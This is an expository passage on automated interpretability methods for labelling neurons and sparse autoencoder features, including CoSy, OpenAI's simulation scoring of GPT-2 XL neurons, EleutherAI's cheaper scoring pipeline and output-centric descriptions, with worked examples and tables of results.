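*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of whether a label fits a unit, which works for any label someone can picture. An image generator draws pictures of the label, and the subject model processes them along with a control set of ordinary photographs. If the label is good, the unit should respond more strongly to the generated pictures than to the photographs.

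CoSy measures this in two ways. The first, AUC, compares every generated image with every control image and is the fraction of these pairs in which the generated image produces the higher activation. Random labels should score about 0.5. If two generated images give activations of 5 and 2, and three controls give 1, 3 and 0, the generated image has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The second measure is the average activation for generated images minus the average for controls, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. In this example it is 1.4.

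As a check, the team tested final-layer neurons, whose classes are known. The true class names scored an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, while random class names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The team then compared labelling methods on 50 units from a late layer of each of six networks. One of the methods was INVERT, which chooses the concept whose images the unit best separates from other images. It needs labelled images, but not labelled pixels.

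| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

CLIP-Dissect and INVERT did well, although INVERT had an advantage because it already uses AUC to choose labels. MILAN did little better than chance. In a separate test on ResNet-18, FALCON, which matches captions to activating images, also did little better than chance. All the methods did worse in ResNet-18's lower layers.

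MILAN's result is surprising because its descriptions had closely matched people's. Kopf and colleagues point out that human annotators describe a unit's top images, so agreeing with them does not show that a description fits the unit's behaviour in general. The image generator probably also contributed to the result. MILAN often writes labels that are hard to draw, such as "white areas" or "nothing", so a low score can reflect a bad picture as well as a bad label.

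A high score is also limited evidence for a label, because CoSy checks whether the unit responds to what the label describes but hardly tests whether it responds to other things. For example, "bullring" could score well for the sports-field unit, since pictures of bullrings should activate it, and "cat" could score well for 4e:55, the InceptionV1 neuron that also responds to cars.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses generated images to find labels as well as test them. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes five images of it, and the unit's average activation on those images becomes the concept's score. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose another concept, and this process runs for ten rounds. For one unit, the first proposal was "pool table", but "weightlifting" produced a stronger response. About a quarter of the concepts that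 LINE found were missing from predefined vocabularies. MAIA, an AI agent, runs a wider range of experiments on vision units than LINE does.

LINE's average AUC on CoSy was 0.95, higher than the other methods, but its search optimises almost exactly what CoSy measures. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured how well each unit's activations correlated with another model's scores for how closely images matched the label. LINE came first on the networks trained on ImageNet, but Describe-and-Dissect, which captions activating image crops and summarises the captions, came first on both networks trained on Places365. The average correlation was below 0.1 for every method and network, so by this measure even the best labels are poor predictors of how strongly a unit responds to a given image.

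### Giving a unit several labels

Most of these methods give each unit one label, based on its highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) instead divides a unit's activations into ranges and searches for a formula for each range. SemanticLens can flag units that may need several labels by sorting a unit's examples into two groups and measuring how much the groups differ in meaning.

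*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) gives each unit five labels, and studies language models rather than image models. PRISM collects 1,000 texts from the top one percent of a unit's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and uses a language model to label each group. The team scored the labels with a version of CoSy that generates text instead of images.

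For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels had an average AUC of 0.85, against 0.64 for an earlier method that writes one label per neuron. But PRISM has a better chance of a high score because it gets five attempts. When the team gave each neuron five labels from other neurons, the best of those scored 0.65, about the same as the earlier method's single label. PRISM's 0.85 is well above this fairer baseline, which suggests that it finds real patterns in these neurons. Averaged over all five labels, its score was only 0.65, and for sparse autoencoder features in a Gemma model the average was 0.43, no better than chance.

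## Having one language model explain another

PRISM uses a language model to write its labels. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had already tried this in May 2023, using GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). Cammarata, who had once sorted curve images by hand, suggested asking GPT-4 for the explanations, and William Saunders worked out how to grade them.

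Grading explanations was the harder problem, because nobody had marked the words that a neuron in GPT-2 XL ought to respond to. Network Dissection could compare a unit with pixels that people had labelled. To grade an explanation, Saunders gave GPT-4 the explanation alone and had it predict the neuron's activations.

### The loop

The procedure has five steps, given here with the settings that Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*:

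1. Run 60,000 random excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training text, each 64 tokens long, through the model and record every neuron's activation at every token.
2. For each neuron, keep the five excerpts that contain its highest activations.
3. Give these excerpts to GPT-4 (the explainer) with each token next to its activation. GPT-4 writes a short explanation.
4. In a separate call, give GPT-4 (now the scorer) that explanation and some new excerpts without their activations. GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activation at every token.
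5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. This is the simulation score.

Bills and colleagues call the scorer a simulator because it imitates the neuron. The simulator's prediction is an average of the numbers on a scale from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability that GPT-4 assigns to each. If GPT-4 assigns 8 a probability of 0.5, 9 a probability of 0.3 and 0 a probability of 0.2, the prediction is 6.7.

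*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces an example in which GPT-4 explained a neuron in the fifth layer of GPT-2 as responding to citations. The survey shows the neuron's predicted and true activations on a passage that quotes the Testament of Moses and gives chapter and verse, and treats the match as confirmation. One passage is a weak test because a different explanation, such as "references to scripture", might have produced similar predictions. The simulation score is a more demanding test because it combines several excerpts.

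### The simulation score

Let aₜ be the true activation at token t and pₜ the predicted one, with averages ā and p̄. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two series:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) ÷ √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(pₜ − p̄)²]

OpenAI's code pools the tokens of all the scoring excerpts before computing the correlation between predicted and true activations, as Chen (2026) notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in proportion, around 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions.

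Suppose the true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the scorer predicts 0, 1, 9, 0 and 0. Both series average 2.

| Token | True activation | Prediction | True minus average | Prediction minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The products add up to 52. The squared differences add up to 48 for the true activations and 62 for the predictions, so the score is 52 ÷ √(48 × 62), or about 0.95.

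The strongest activation accounts for most of this score. The scorer missed the weak response at the fifth token, but this lowered the score only slightly. If it had swapped its predictions for the third and fifth tokens, so that the 9 came at the end, the score would have dropped to −0.04.

The score depends on the pattern of the predictions, not their scale, so doubling every prediction in the table would leave it at 0.95. Bills and colleagues had a calibration step that rescaled predictions to the neuron's own range, but, as Chen points out, such rescaling cannot change the correlation unless it reverses the order of the predictions.

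The square of the score is the share of the variation in the true activations that the predictions account for once they are rescaled to fit as well as possible. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64 percent, and a score of 0.15 to about 2 percent.

### Choosing the texts to score on

Random excerpts show how a unit behaves on ordinary text, but many units are active too rarely to be scored reliably on a few of them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical unit that responds only to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01 percent of tokens. Five random excerpts of 64 tokens contain 320 tokens, so the unit would be inactive on all of them about 97 percent of the time. The true activations would then not vary, so the correlation would be undefined (zero divided by zero).

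Bills and colleagues therefore also scored explanations on a mixture of texts, five with very high activations and five random ones. This is top-and-random scoring, and it guarantees that the neuron fires somewhere in the sample. It can also give a very different result from random-only scoring. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to citations and weakly to web addresses, and GPT-4 explains it as "citations":

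| Excerpt | True activations | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Random (contains a web address) | 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Top (contains a citation) | 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 |

The score is −0.2 on the random excerpt alone but 0.95 on both excerpts together, even though the explanation still leaves out web addresses. Top-and-random scoring thus favours explanations of whatever activates a neuron most, which is also what the explainer was given. The score can be far too high for polysemantic neurons. The scorer can also raise the score by predicting high values throughout the top excerpts without identifying the right words.

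Scoring often misses an explanation that is too broad, with either choice of texts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as firing on "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but it can still get a perfect score unless "2001" appears in the sample. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also argues that simulation scoring mostly rewards an explanation for covering the neuron's activations, and that random texts rarely penalise it for being too broad.

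### Checking the score against the model's output

A prediction error might make no difference to what GPT-2 XL writes next, or it might make a large one, and a correlation between activations cannot distinguish the two cases. Bills and colleagues tested this with ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*. The researchers run the subject model on a text but replace one neuron's activations with the scorer's predictions, then measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move. They repeat the run with the neuron fixed at its average activation, as if nothing were known about it. The score is:

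ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) ÷ (change with average activation)

Each change is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If using the predictions changes the output by 0.002 and using the average changes it by 0.008, the ablation score is 0.75. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no more useful than the average.

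Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so the team used the correlation for most of the study after finding that it was a reasonable substitute. An explanation might help GPT-4 predict activations while meaning little to a person, so they also asked human contractors to compare explanations. The contractors preferred the ones with higher scores.

### How well GPT-4 explained the neurons

Most of the explanations were poor. OpenAI's announcement post, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700. Either figure is well under one percent of the neurons. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives the average score as 0.15, and Chen obtained 0.160 from GPT-4's published predictions for a sample of 400 neurons. At these scores, the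 predictions account for two or three percent of the variation in a typical neuron's activations.

OpenAI takes a score of 0.8 to mean that GPT-4's explanation accounts for most of a neuron's behaviour at its highest activations, so a neuron with that score may not be fully explained. It also says that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 explained many interesting neurons poorly.

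OpenAI later found a small error in the data. According to an August 2023 notice reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, it had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different activation function from the original. In GPT-2 small, half of the activations were off by no more than 0.009, and one in a thousand by more than 0.17. The model's behaviour was reportedly very similar, so the error is unlikely to explain the low scores.

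#### Early and late layers

Scores were lower in deeper layers, and Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-explained neurons were mostly in the early layers. This fits the hand-written labels of Geva and colleagues, who found that lower layers mostly responded to surface wording. A neuron that fires on one particular word is easy to describe and simulate.

A language model is hardly necessary to explain a neuron whose activation depends only on the current token. For comparison, Bills and colleagues predicted each neuron's behaviour from a table of its average activation on each token. The table ignores context, so it fails on neurons that respond to a word in some sentences but not in others. Dan Mossing, a member of the team, used these failures to find more interesting neurons, including some that respond to similes.

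#### Larger subject models

The team also applied the method to subject models of different sizes, and scores dropped sharply as the models grew. OpenAI suggests this may be because later layers are harder to explain. The drop is a serious weakness, since the models that people most want to understand are far larger than GPT-2 XL, which has only 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights).

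#### Stronger explainers and better prompts

Scores rose slowly as explainers got stronger, and OpenAI found that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Larger scorers predicted activations better, but still not as well as people. Any score in the study may therefore be too low, because a scorer can misapply a good explanation.

Part of the gap between explainers came from the prompt. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and activations with the plain excerpt, followed by the words on which the neuron was most active. They then scored explanations of random neurons in GPT-2 XL, using a GPT-3.5 model as the scorer:

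| Explainer | Original prompt | Plain text with a list of words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.096 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4 | 0.121 | 0.124 |

With the simpler prompt, GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4. GPT-4's own results did not change significantly, which suggests that the earlier prompt's format had lowered GPT-3.5's performance. But no combination of model and prompt came close to explaining a typical neuron.

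*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports that five top-activating excerpts worked best for writing explanations. Adding more brought no significant gain, and including excerpts with lower activations reduced the score. This drop is not a good reason to ignore lower activations, because an explainer that concentrates on the top of the range has an advantage when half of the scoring excerpts also come from there.

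#### Revising an explanation

Leo Gao, another member of the team, noticed that GPT-4's explanations tended to be too broad. For example, if a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", GPT-4 might explain it as "the word 'stop'". The top excerpts all contain "stop", so they don't contradict this explanation.

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 propose new sentences that might prove the explanation wrong. They ran these sentences through the subject model, and GPT-4 revised the explanation based on the activations. In this case, "She waited at the bus stop" would produce a low activation, showing that the word alone is not enough to produce a high one. OpenAI reports that revision raised scores.

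The result still depends on which sentences GPT-4 writes. If it tests "don't stop" but not "won't stop", the revised explanation may become too narrow. EleutherAI raises this problem for any test in which a language model writes the examples.

### Changing the units

A low score could mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern, or that the neuron has no pattern short enough to describe. To distinguish these cases, the team wrote "neuron puzzles", artificial sets of activations with a known correct explanation. A wrong answer to a puzzle must mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern. Real neurons have no known correct explanation, so the team also looked for units that would be easier to explain.

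They searched layer 10 for mixtures of neurons, called directions. They started from a random direction and had GPT-4 explain it and predict its activations. Then they held the predictions fixed and adjusted the proportions of neurons in the mixture so that its true activations correlated more closely with the predictions. They repeated these two steps, with a new explanation each time.

The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the individual neurons in layer 10. This average was higher than the scores of about 98.5 percent of the neurons in the original study. So GPT-4 could write explanations that scored well when given suitable units. But the search adjusted each direction to fit GPT-4's predictions, and the BERT study found that people see patterns even in random directions. A high score here shows that the layer contains a describable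 direction, but not that GPT-2 XL uses it. Sparse autoencoders also look for directions, but without an explainer.

Bills and colleagues also trained subject models with other activation functions, including a sparse one that makes fewer neurons active at once. OpenAI reports that this approach improved scores, but it requires training a new model, so it doesn't help explain existing models.

### Limits that OpenAI acknowledged

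The method explains what triggers a neuron but not what the neuron does next. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might be making a capital letter more likely or counting sentences, and the explanation "full stops" would score well in both cases. The omission can be large, as it is for the neuron in Llama that promotes the token "John".

An explanation also describes only a correlation between text and activations. The method does not examine the weights that produce the activations, so an explanation with a high score could fail badly on kinds of text missing from the sample. For instance, a neuron that seems to detect French might instead be responding to accented letters, in which case it would also activate on Vietnamese.

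Some neurons may have no adequate short explanation. They could respond to many unrelated things, or to one thing that people have no word for. OpenAI expected to need longer or more structured hypotheses, and hoped that models would eventually form and test them as researchers do.

The last problem was the number of tokens required. Lee and colleagues measured the original explanation prompt at 2,338 tokens per neuron, or about 720 million for all of GPT-2 XL. Scoring on ten excerpts requires predictions for another 640 tokens per neuron, or nearly 200 million in total, and revising the explanations adds more calls to both models.

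Later pipelines largely replaced simulation with scores that take less compute, including five introduced in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The explanation step has stayed in wider use. For example, Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page offers a modified version of OpenAI's prompt with newer models. Some smaller studies still use simulation. *NeuronScope* (2026) grades explanations of polysemantic neurons by the correlation between simulated and actual activations, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) includes simulation as one of four scores, using Gemini Flash instead of GPT-4.

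## Explaining millions of features at lower cost

Sparse autoencoders made the labelling job much bigger. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI used autoencoders with about 131,000 features for each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized language model from Google. The total was about 5.5 million features, 18 times the number of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Simulation would cost too much at this scale, so the team built a cheaper pipeline. They describe it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and released it as a software library called delphi.

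### Collecting examples and writing explanations

The pipeline has four steps:

1. Run 10 million tokens of web text through the subject model, 256 tokens at a time, and record every feature's activations.
2. For each feature, choose 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each.
3. Give the examples to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating tokens in double angle brackets and their activations listed after each example. The explainer writes a short explanation.
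4. Give the explanation to a scorer, which uses it to tell activating texts from other texts.

One sample in the explainer's prompt has the idiom "over the moon" in brackets, followed by activations of 5, 6 and 9 for its three tokens. The sample explanation is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". This layout keeps the sentence readable, and Lee and colleagues had found that readable sentences work better than a long column of tokens and numbers.

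Some features activate too rarely to be explained. In the Gemma autoencoders with 131,000 features, 15 percent of features never activated on the 10 million tokens, and 30 percent activated no more than 200 times. When the team switched to the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoders' training data, only 1 percent never activated. A feature can therefore look dead because the researcher chose the wrong text. The 32-token limit also makes it harder to explain features that depend on a longer passage, which the team left for later work.

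Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing explanations costs $200 per million features. This looks low, because their figures for scoring imply a price of about $0.34 per million tokens. At that price, showing forty 32-token examples for each feature (1,280 tokens) would cost over $400 per million features, before adding the instructions. Even then, writing an explanation would cost far less than grading it by simulation.

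### Five new scores

In simulation, the scorer predicts a feature's activation at every token. A sparse autoencoder's features are inactive on almost all tokens, so most of the variation in a feature's activations comes from whether it is active at all. The team therefore treats an explanation as a classifier that should separate activating texts from the rest. Four of their five scores measure how well it does this.

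In detection, the scorer uses the explanation to predict which of five texts activate the feature. If the explanation is about the "tight end" position in American football, the scorer should accept a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The scorer doesn't have to find the word that activates the feature.

Fuzzing also tests whether an explanation picks out the right words. Some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer predicts whether they are the ones that activate the feature. It should accept the Gronkowski sentence when "tight end" is marked, but reject a sentence about line coaches when "about" is marked.

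A plain percentage of correct answers can be misleading for either score. With 20 activating and 5 non-activating texts, a scorer that always answers "yes" is right 80 percent of the time without using the explanation. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two kinds of text:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating texts accepted + share of non-activating texts rejected)

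The scorer that always answers "yes" gets ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as guessing. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples per feature. The two measures are identical when these numbers are equal.

Surprisal scoring checks whether an explanation makes a text easier to predict. A language model computes the text's log-probability twice, once after the explanation and once after the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences". The explanation's information value for that text is the log-probability after the explanation minus the log-probability after the placeholder. If the explanation is "text about banks", a passage about bank branches might go from −46 after the placeholder to −40 after the explanation, which gives an information value of 6. A football report might go from −49 to −50, which gives −1. Each activating text is paired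 with each non-activating text, and the score is the AUC, here the fraction of pairs in which the activating text has the higher information value.

Embedding scoring works like a search engine. A small model turns the explanation and each text into a list of numbers, and the score is again an AUC, based on how similar each text's list is to the explanation's. The team used a model with 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion did not significantly improve the scores.

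Intervention scoring measures what the feature does to the output. The subject model continues a prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature's activation raised. A scorer then estimates how probable the explanation is as a description of each continuation:

intervention score = average of [log p(explanation | text with feature raised) − log p(explanation | normal text)]

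If the explanation "reputation" has a probability of 0.02 after the altered text and 0.005 after the normal text, this prompt contributes ln 4, or about 1.4, to the score. Strengthening a feature enough can make the model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe whatever the feature normally does. The team therefore compares features only when the interventions change the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount.

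| Score | What the scorer works from | Question | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Explanation and text | How strongly does the feature respond at each token? | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | Explanation and text | Does this text activate the feature? | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Explanation and text with marked tokens | Do these tokens activate it? | $676 |
| Surprisal | Text after the explanation or a placeholder | Does the explanation make the text easier to predict? | not given |
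| Embedding | Explanation and text as lists of numbers | How similar are they? | $50 |
| Intervention | Text written with and without the feature raised | Does raising the feature make the explanation more likely? | not given |

The prices assume 100 texts per feature, with Llama 70B as the scorer for every method except embedding. Simulation costs $3,600 only if the scorer can predict a whole text's activations at once. This requires the probabilities of the tokens in the prompt, which the companies behind leading closed models do not provide. Predicting activations one token at a time costs about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing.

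The choice of scorer widens the cost gap between simulation and fuzzing. Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet give similar detection and fuzzing scores, but Claude gives higher simulation scores. The paper therefore suggests comparing the cost of fuzzing by Llama, $676, with that of simulation by Claude, at least $31,500. Even detection is expensive compared with writing the explanations, at $5,880 per million features.

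### How far the scores agree

The team computed all the text-based scores for 800 explanations of Gemma features to see whether the cheaper scores could replace simulation. People also rated 81 explanations on a four-point scale, comparing each one with at least five texts. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two scores put the explanations in the same order.

| Score | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
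|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Simulation | 1 | 0.60 |

Fuzzing is a reasonable substitute for simulation and matches the human ratings slightly better than simulation does. But the top human rating was for explanations that described which tokens activate the feature, so the scale favoured scores that test individual tokens. Embedding and surprisal scores correlate at 0.79, probably because both mostly measure whether the explanation fits the text as a whole.

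Individual features show why the scores disagree. One explanation, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise the right verbs once they were marked, but almost any sentence contains such a verb, so the explanation did not help it pick out activating texts. Another explanation, describing web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because simulation required the scorer to work out which part of the address activated the feature.

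Paulo and colleagues recommend using several scores. The embedding score can quickly separate the worst explanations from the best, while detection and fuzzing together can show whether an explanation has the right kind of text but the wrong words, or the reverse.

### Features against neurons

The team used the same scores to compare features with neurons from the same models. Neurons are rarely completely inactive, so they counted a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 most active on a token. These are the median scores:

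| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Features of an untrained autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Features did much better than neurons in both models. Llama's neurons did no better than the features of an autoencoder with random weights. Gemma's neurons scored even lower, at 0.59 and 0.57, when the team counted only the 256 most active neurons on each token. But the comparison favors features, because they are naturally off most of the time, while the cut-off for neurons is arbitrary and discards their weaker responses.

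It is also unclear how much of the features' advantage comes from training the autoencoder. The untrained autoencoder scored close to chance in this test, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines are competitive with fully trained autoencoders on four standard metrics.

### Showing the explainer weaker examples

An explainer that receives only the strongest examples tends to describe only those. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the 40 examples: from the top of the activation range, at random from the whole range, or in equal numbers from each part. They tested all the explanations on texts from each tenth of the range.

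| Examples given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each part | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Weaker examples raised the median fuzzing score by 0.03 or 0.04, but the embedding score fell. The fuzzing gain is small, since scores for the middle half of the features span almost 0.2. The test also favoured explanations written from the whole range of activations, just as OpenAI's top-and-random test favoured explanations of the strongest activations.

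The effect on a single feature can be much larger. The explainer described one feature, based on its strongest examples, as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. With examples from the whole range, it added cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy to the description, and the fuzzing score rose from 0.8 to 0.95. But a varied sample can also hide the pattern. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a description about food, which scored 0.89, while a random sample led to a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57.

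Other changes to the prompt made less difference. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 40 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, but using 60 did not raise it further. Asking the explainer to reason step by step took longer without significantly improving the explanations. Llama 70B scored higher as the explainer than the smaller Llama 8B (0.76 against 0.70), but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better, scoring 0.75, the same as a human labeller.

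### What triggers a feature and what it causes

All of these explanations describe the text that activates a feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a feature whose effect is quite different. It activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, so an explainer that reads those sentences would write something like "competition in business". But amplifying the feature makes the model produce more words related to war. The two descriptions are compatible because the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Either description alone would be misleading. For example, a developer with only the first might amplify the feature to get more text about business.

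One way to find a feature's effect is to compare its direction with the model's output weights, which contain a list of numbers for each token. In its last step, a language model multiplies its internal state by each token's list, item by item, and adds up the products. The sum is the token's logit, a raw score that the model then converts into a probability. The same calculation on a feature's direction gives the feature's effect on each logit. For example, if the direction is (2, 1) and the lists for "war", "battle" and "invoice" are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 1), the feature adds 3 to the logit of "war", adds 2 to that of "battle" and subtracts 1 from that of "invoice", leaving out a normalisation step. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this method VocabProj. It takes one matrix multiplication, after which an explainer describes the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

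Their other method, TokenChange, directly measures a feature's effect on the output. They run 32 random prompts through the subject model, set the feature to a high value, and give the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most. Unlike VocabProj, this includes effects that pass through later layers.

The team tested the descriptions in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. For the output test, the subject model continued prompts such as "I think" with the feature amplified, and with each of two other features amplified. A judge model had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description. A meaningless description would pass the input test about half the time and the output test about a third of the time.

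Descriptions written from activating examples usually did better on the input test, and those from output tokens did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 percent. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally did best. For Gemma-2 features, this beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percent on both tests. It worked whether the explainer received all the raw evidence or the team joined the finished descriptions, but having a language model summarise the separate descriptions gave worse results.

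Paulo and colleagues found something similar with intervention scoring. One Gemma feature makes the model write words about reputation, but it has no simple description in terms of its inputs and a detection score of only 0.6. In the layer they studied most closely, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. So some features that look unexplained may just need a different kind of explanation. Intervention scores were low throughout the early layers, whose features are further from the output.

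Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate seemingly dead features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this for Gemma features that had no known activating example.

### Explaining features from their weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, explain features without example texts or an explainer. In the autoencoder, a feature's encoder weights determine when it activates, and its decoder weights are the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Comparing the encoder weights with the subject model's lists for input tokens shows which tokens activate the feature. Comparing the decoder weights with the output lists shows which tokens the feature promotes, as in VocabProj.

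The resulting list of tokens is useful only if the tokens have something in common. Liu and Deng require the top ten tokens to have similar spellings and similar lists of numbers in the model, and the feature's effect to fall mainly on a few tokens. One feature that passed has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among its top tokens. On average, 24 percent of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26 percent in Gemma-2-9B. These percentages depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, so they are not estimates of how many features have a meaning. The spelling rule also favours features about a single word, so a feature for sarcasm could easily fail.

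To check that the token lists reflect what the model does, Liu and Deng set features to zero on the texts that activated them most. They compared pairs of similar features, one that had passed and one that had failed. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the feature that had passed changed the logit of its top token more. The median change across layers was 0.8 to 7.1 for features that had passed and 0.02 to 0.13 for those that had failed. This is strong evidence that the lists identify real effects, but it doesn't show that they predict activations on new text as well as a written explanation does.

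Comparing encoder and decoder weights also shows where a method based only on outputs fails. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the early layers had a coherent list of output tokens, but many had a coherent list of input tokens. The last layers showed the opposite pattern. Features that mainly affect attention, which moves information between positions in a text, may have no coherent list of either kind.

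Readers given a list of tokens still have to write the explanation themselves. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to write one directly from a feature's decoder direction. They report that the model also works for features it was not trained on and for separately trained autoencoders.

### Training a better explainer

A language model given the same evidence several times will write different explanations, some much better than others. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, used this variation to explain all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for Transluce, a research lab. For one neuron, GPT-4o mini's five attempts included "specific terms related to technical information", which had a simulation score of 0.01, and "word fragments 'ab', 'stab', 'LAB'", which scored 0.86. Keeping the best of several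 attempts can therefore produce a good explanation for a neuron even when one attempt fails.

More attempts bring smaller and smaller gains, so the team trained the explainer to write good explanations sooner:

1. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons, separately for the neuron's most positive and most negative activations.
2. A scorer predicted the activations from each explanation, and the team kept the explanation with the highest simulation score.
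3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to produce that explanation from the activating examples.
4. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 explanations for each direction of every neuron, and the scorer again chose the best.

The model without fine-tuning would have needed about 150 attempts to match the fine-tuned model's result with 50. The team then fine-tuned the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the chosen explanations of 8,000 neurons, and it scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. But the published explanations come from GPT-4o mini because it was faster to run.

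Scoring so many attempts with a large model would have been too slow, so Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations. Writing and scoring all the explanations cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. EleutherAI's pipeline produces one explanation and a detection score for less than a cent per feature, so Transluce paid several times as much per neuron for its extra attempts.

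The explanations scored an average of 0.61 on 100 test neurons, slightly above a human expert's, but the scorer was fine-tuned on similar explanations. With an ordinary Llama 70B as the scorer, the average was 0.38. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned scorer may learn links between wording and activations that mean nothing to a person. Most of the test texts also came from the top of the activation range.

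Choosing explanations by simulation score makes them better at describing what activates a neuron, but not how the neuron affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that Transluce's explanations beat every other method on the input test, but that descriptions based on output tokens did better on the output test.

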